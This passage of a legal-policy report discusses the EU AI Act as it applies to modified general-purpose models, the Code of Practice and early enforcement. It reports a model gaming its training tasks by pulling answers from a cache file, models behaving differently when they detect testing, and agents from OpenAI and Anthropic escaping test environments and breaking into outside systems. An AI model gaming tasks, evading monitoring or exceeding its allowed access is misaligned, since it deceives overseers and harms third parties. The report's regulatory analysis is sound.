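Composer 2 meets the Commission's indicator, since code counts as text under the guidelines and the model's training took far more than 10^23 FLOP. A model that meets the indicator can still be too narrow to qualify as general-purpose, like the Commission's examples of models that only transcribe speech, generate music or sharpen images.

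Composer 2 is much broader than any of these. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says it can answer questions, write plans, search the web and monitor long-running jobs. It also completed 61.7 per cent of Terminal-Bench, which Cursor criticises for including abstract puzzles, such as computing chess moves, that have little to do with ordinary software engineering. That score is some evidence of wider ability. The model also began as a general one, and Cursor would need to show that specialised training removed much of that generality. Even software engineering alone arguably involves "a wide range of distinct tasks", as Article 3(63) requires. A court could disagree, but Composer 2 is more likely than not a general-purpose model.

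### What a modifier must do

A modifier that becomes a provider has duties under Article 53 only for its own changes. It adds information about the modification to the existing technical documentation, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it used for the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this limit is meant to support innovation. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

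For Composer 2, Cursor would have to describe its code dataset and its reinforcement learning, but not Moonshot's 30 trillion training tokens. It would presumably also have to name the original model, because it would be adding to existing documentation. According to BestHub, users discovered after the launch that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5, and Robinson promised to be clearer about the base model next time.

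The Article 55 duties for systemic risk are much harder to confine to the modification. Paragraph 71 requires the modifier to meet the obligations for models with systemic risk, and the guidelines do not limit those obligations to its changes. Such a limit would make little sense in practice, because testers examine the behaviour of the finished model, which results from both companies' training.

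Cursor's experience shows why the Commission does not rely on the original provider's risk assessment. Moonshot, the original provider, could not have tested for behaviour that emerged in Cursor's later training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model found increasingly sophisticated ways around its training tasks. In one case, Cursor deleted a function and asked the model to rebuild it, and the model recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Cassano says the models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently in it than in real use.

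It is also unclear whether Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are one model or two. The Commission's rule that a provider's later work belongs to the same model does not settle this, because Moonshot did the original pre-training and Cursor started both from the same Kimi checkpoint. If they are two models, Cursor needs separate documentation for each.

### Compute as a measure of change

The main weakness of the one-third criterion is that a modification's effects need not be proportional to the compute it uses. A company can remove much of a model's safety training with a small amount of fine-tuning, far below the threshold. The test in paragraph 62 could still make that company a provider, because it includes a significant change in systemic risk and the compute figure is only an indicator. In its *General FAQ*, however, the Commission says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances",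 when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company reading this would reasonably conclude that it has no duties below the threshold.

A relative threshold also permits more retraining of larger models. If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, another company can use up to 10^26 FLOP to modify it without meeting the criterion. That is ten times the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a new model. Three companies could also retrain a model in turn, each using 30 per cent of the original compute, and together almost double its total training compute without any of them becoming a provider.

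The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications met the criterion in July 2025. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking", expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute, and says it may change its approach. Composer 2 appeared eight months later with about nine times the required compute, which supports the Commission's prediction about heavy retraining. The objection about modifications that use little compute but have serious effects remains, because these will not meet the criterion even as other modifiers use more compute.

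Cursor says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. If so, the one-third criterion would not apply to that model, because there would be no earlier developer's model to compare it with. The two companies would have to establish which of them is the provider under the ordinary definition.

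## Signing or refusing the Code of Practice, and the first enforcement

Providers must be able to show that they meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. Many of the best-known developers do this through the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only one of its three chapters.

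### Signatories and providers

The Act puts duties on providers, while the Code consists of commitments by "Signatories". A company becomes a Signatory when someone with authority to bind it, such as a senior executive, sends a signed form to the AI Office. According to the European Commission, a company that is not yet a provider but expects to become one may also sign. A signature is therefore at most evidence that a company sees itself as a provider or plans to become one.

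Refusing to sign does not affect a company's status either. If Meta has placed Llama 4 on the EU market, it is the provider of Llama 4 whether or not it signs the Code. A Signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would still have all its duties under the Act.

### The three chapters

The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, although other providers may also sign it if they specify which of their models it will cover.

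The Code's *Transparency Chapter*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute has copied online, includes a form for the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. Signatories keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. They publish contact details so that downstream providers can request information, and they normally answer requests for additional information within 14 days.

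In the copyright chapter, Signatories commit to writing a copyright policy, keeping it up to date and following it. The chapter does not change copyright law, so a company could follow every measure and still infringe someone's copyright.

The safety and security chapter is much more demanding. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises the chapter's ten commitments. A Signatory first adopts a written framework for managing systemic risk. For each model, it identifies the risks, develops scenarios for them, runs evaluations and estimates how serious each risk is. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. Before release, it reports its reasoning and safeguards to the AI Office in a Model Report. The other commitments include security against theft, clear internal responsibilities and the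 reporting of serious incidents. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, since stealing it would give the thief little new.

Like the guidelines, the Code requires anyone who modifies a model to document only the modification. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and slightly larger "small mid-caps" may put less detail in their Model Reports where their size requires it, but they must still assess the risks.

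The Code does not cover the public summary of training content, notification to the Commission or the appointment of an EU representative, so Signatories must deal with these separately.

### What signing changes

Under paragraph 94 of the guidelines, the European Commission focuses its supervision of Signatories on whether they follow the Code. A company that leaves out a chapter loses this benefit for the duties that chapter covers. Under paragraph 96, the Commission may also reduce a fine to reflect commitments that the company has implemented, but signing alone would not qualify it for a reduction.

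Under paragraph 95, non-signatories must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

The Code gives providers weaker legal protection than a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies develop at the Commission's request. If a provider meets a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding duties unless they can show otherwise. Following the Code creates no such presumption of conformity, and according to its introduction, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission regards the Code as a temporary tool until harmonised standards are ready.

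### Full signature, one chapter or none

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. The other twelve are WRITER, ServiceNow, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Cursor and Moonshot are not on the list.

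The list of signatories has changed since Kroet (2025) reported 26 early names for Euronews. An earlier version of the European Commission's page had 28 names, eight of which are no longer listed, including Lawise, Humane Technology and Cyber Institute. The Commission does not explain why. The companies may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have decided that they were neither providers nor likely to become providers.

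The Commission lists xAI separately, as a signatory of the safety and security chapter only. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets its documentation and copyright duties. When it announced its decision in July 2025, xAI said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code of Practice. He said it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act, and warned that it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe.

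| | Full signatory, such as Mistral AI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Code | Other adequate means | Other adequate means |
| Copyright policy | Code | Other adequate means | Other adequate means |
| Systemic risk, if the company has such a model | Code | Code | Other adequate means |

The Code is voluntary, so it cannot extend Meta's legal duties. If Meta thinks a measure goes beyond Article 53 or 55, it can leave the measure out and explain why the Act does not require it. Kaplan's objection still has some force, because the suggested gap analysis makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that reject it. Meta would have to justify its departures from a document it considers excessive, and would probably have to answer more questions than its competitors.

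### Reactions to the Code and the guidelines

Smaller technology companies worried about the cost. ACT, a trade association for app developers, argued that a draft of the Code held small firms to the same standards as major developers and offered only general references to flexibility. The final Code partly addresses this with the documentation form and the shorter Model Report, but a small company with a very capable model still has to do most of the same work. Business leaders have continued to ask for lighter rules. In October 2026, The54, a coalition of entrepreneurs and scientists, published an open letter titled *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution*. It puts simplification first among its five priorities, though it concerns European AI policy in general.

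Some of the politicians who negotiated the Act feared that the Code would be too weak. While experts were still drafting it, Benifei and Artigas (2025) and other negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, they asked her to reject any Code that failed to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy from systemic risks. The Commission later approved the final text. When enforcement began, the European Commission (2026), in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, named threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

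Rightsholders objected to the copyright provisions for the opposite reason to xAI: they thought them too weak. In a joint statement of 30 July 2025, a coalition of creative-industry organisations said that the Code, the guidelines and the template for training summaries did not meaningfully protect intellectual property. The Code does not change rightsholders' rights under copyright law, but they need to know what developers trained on to exercise those rights. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, by August 2026 many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none at all.

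Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that as the Commission's power to impose fines approached, researchers and civil-society groups urged it to act "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, because only about 35 people worked on enforcement. A Commission official put the office's total staff at 145, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 EU budget.

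### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they have systemic risk. It also expects them to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55.

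Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but did not name them. The Commission had not contacted every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. It asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These included developers that had not published a training summary and others that had ignored informal questions about copyright.

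Companies must answer the Commission's formal requests. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request, and can fine the company if it still does not answer.

### Complaints by downstream providers

Companies that build products on general-purpose models can also report a model provider's possible breach of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). For example, a tutoring company could complain that its supplier had refused to explain the model's limitations.

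The complainant must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The complainant cannot remain anonymous, although the Commission treats complaints confidentially. People who work with providers can report violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

The complaint must concern a provider that has placed a general-purpose model on the EU market, and Article 89(2) requires the complainant to give that provider's point of contact. This is easy if the complainant buys access to the model directly from its developer. If the complainant got the model through a cloud platform, or after another company had retrained it, the complainant may first have to work out who the provider is, and may lack the compute figures to do so.

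### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The most prominent enforcement case concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

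In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

In November, the Commission asked for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

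The European Commission may now open formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it could do so that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. An implementing regulation from the Commission sets out how it opens and closes proceedings that may lead to a fine, and how providers must give it access to models for evaluation.

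The reported legal dispute is over whether the Act covers the tests, not who provides the models. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act on incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

If the models were already on the EU market, the companies could hardly rely on an exemption for testing before release. If they were not, the Commission could argue, as it does in the guidelines, that a provider's duties begin with the large pre-training run if the provider intends to release the model. A court might find that this narrows the exemption too much.

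OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the safety and security chapter, in which they promise to reduce risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life. The Commission can ask whether they kept those promises, but it can fine them only for breaching the Act, so signing does not determine whether the exemption applies.

### Checking what providers declare

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy and safety, sent an open letter to the European Council, made up of the EU's heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. As Uuk reports, they want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what providers declare about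 their models, including evaluation results and the compute used.

Compute figures can determine both who is a provider and which duties apply. A company that retrains someone else's model could report that it used 30 per cent of the original compute when it used 40, and so appear to be below the one-third criterion. A developer could understate its total to appear to be below 10^25 FLOP and avoid the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can designate a highly capable model despite a low reported figure, but it would learn little from its evaluations about how much compute went into training. To check the compute figure, the AI Office would need evidence such as chip logs, training records or invoices from cloud companies.
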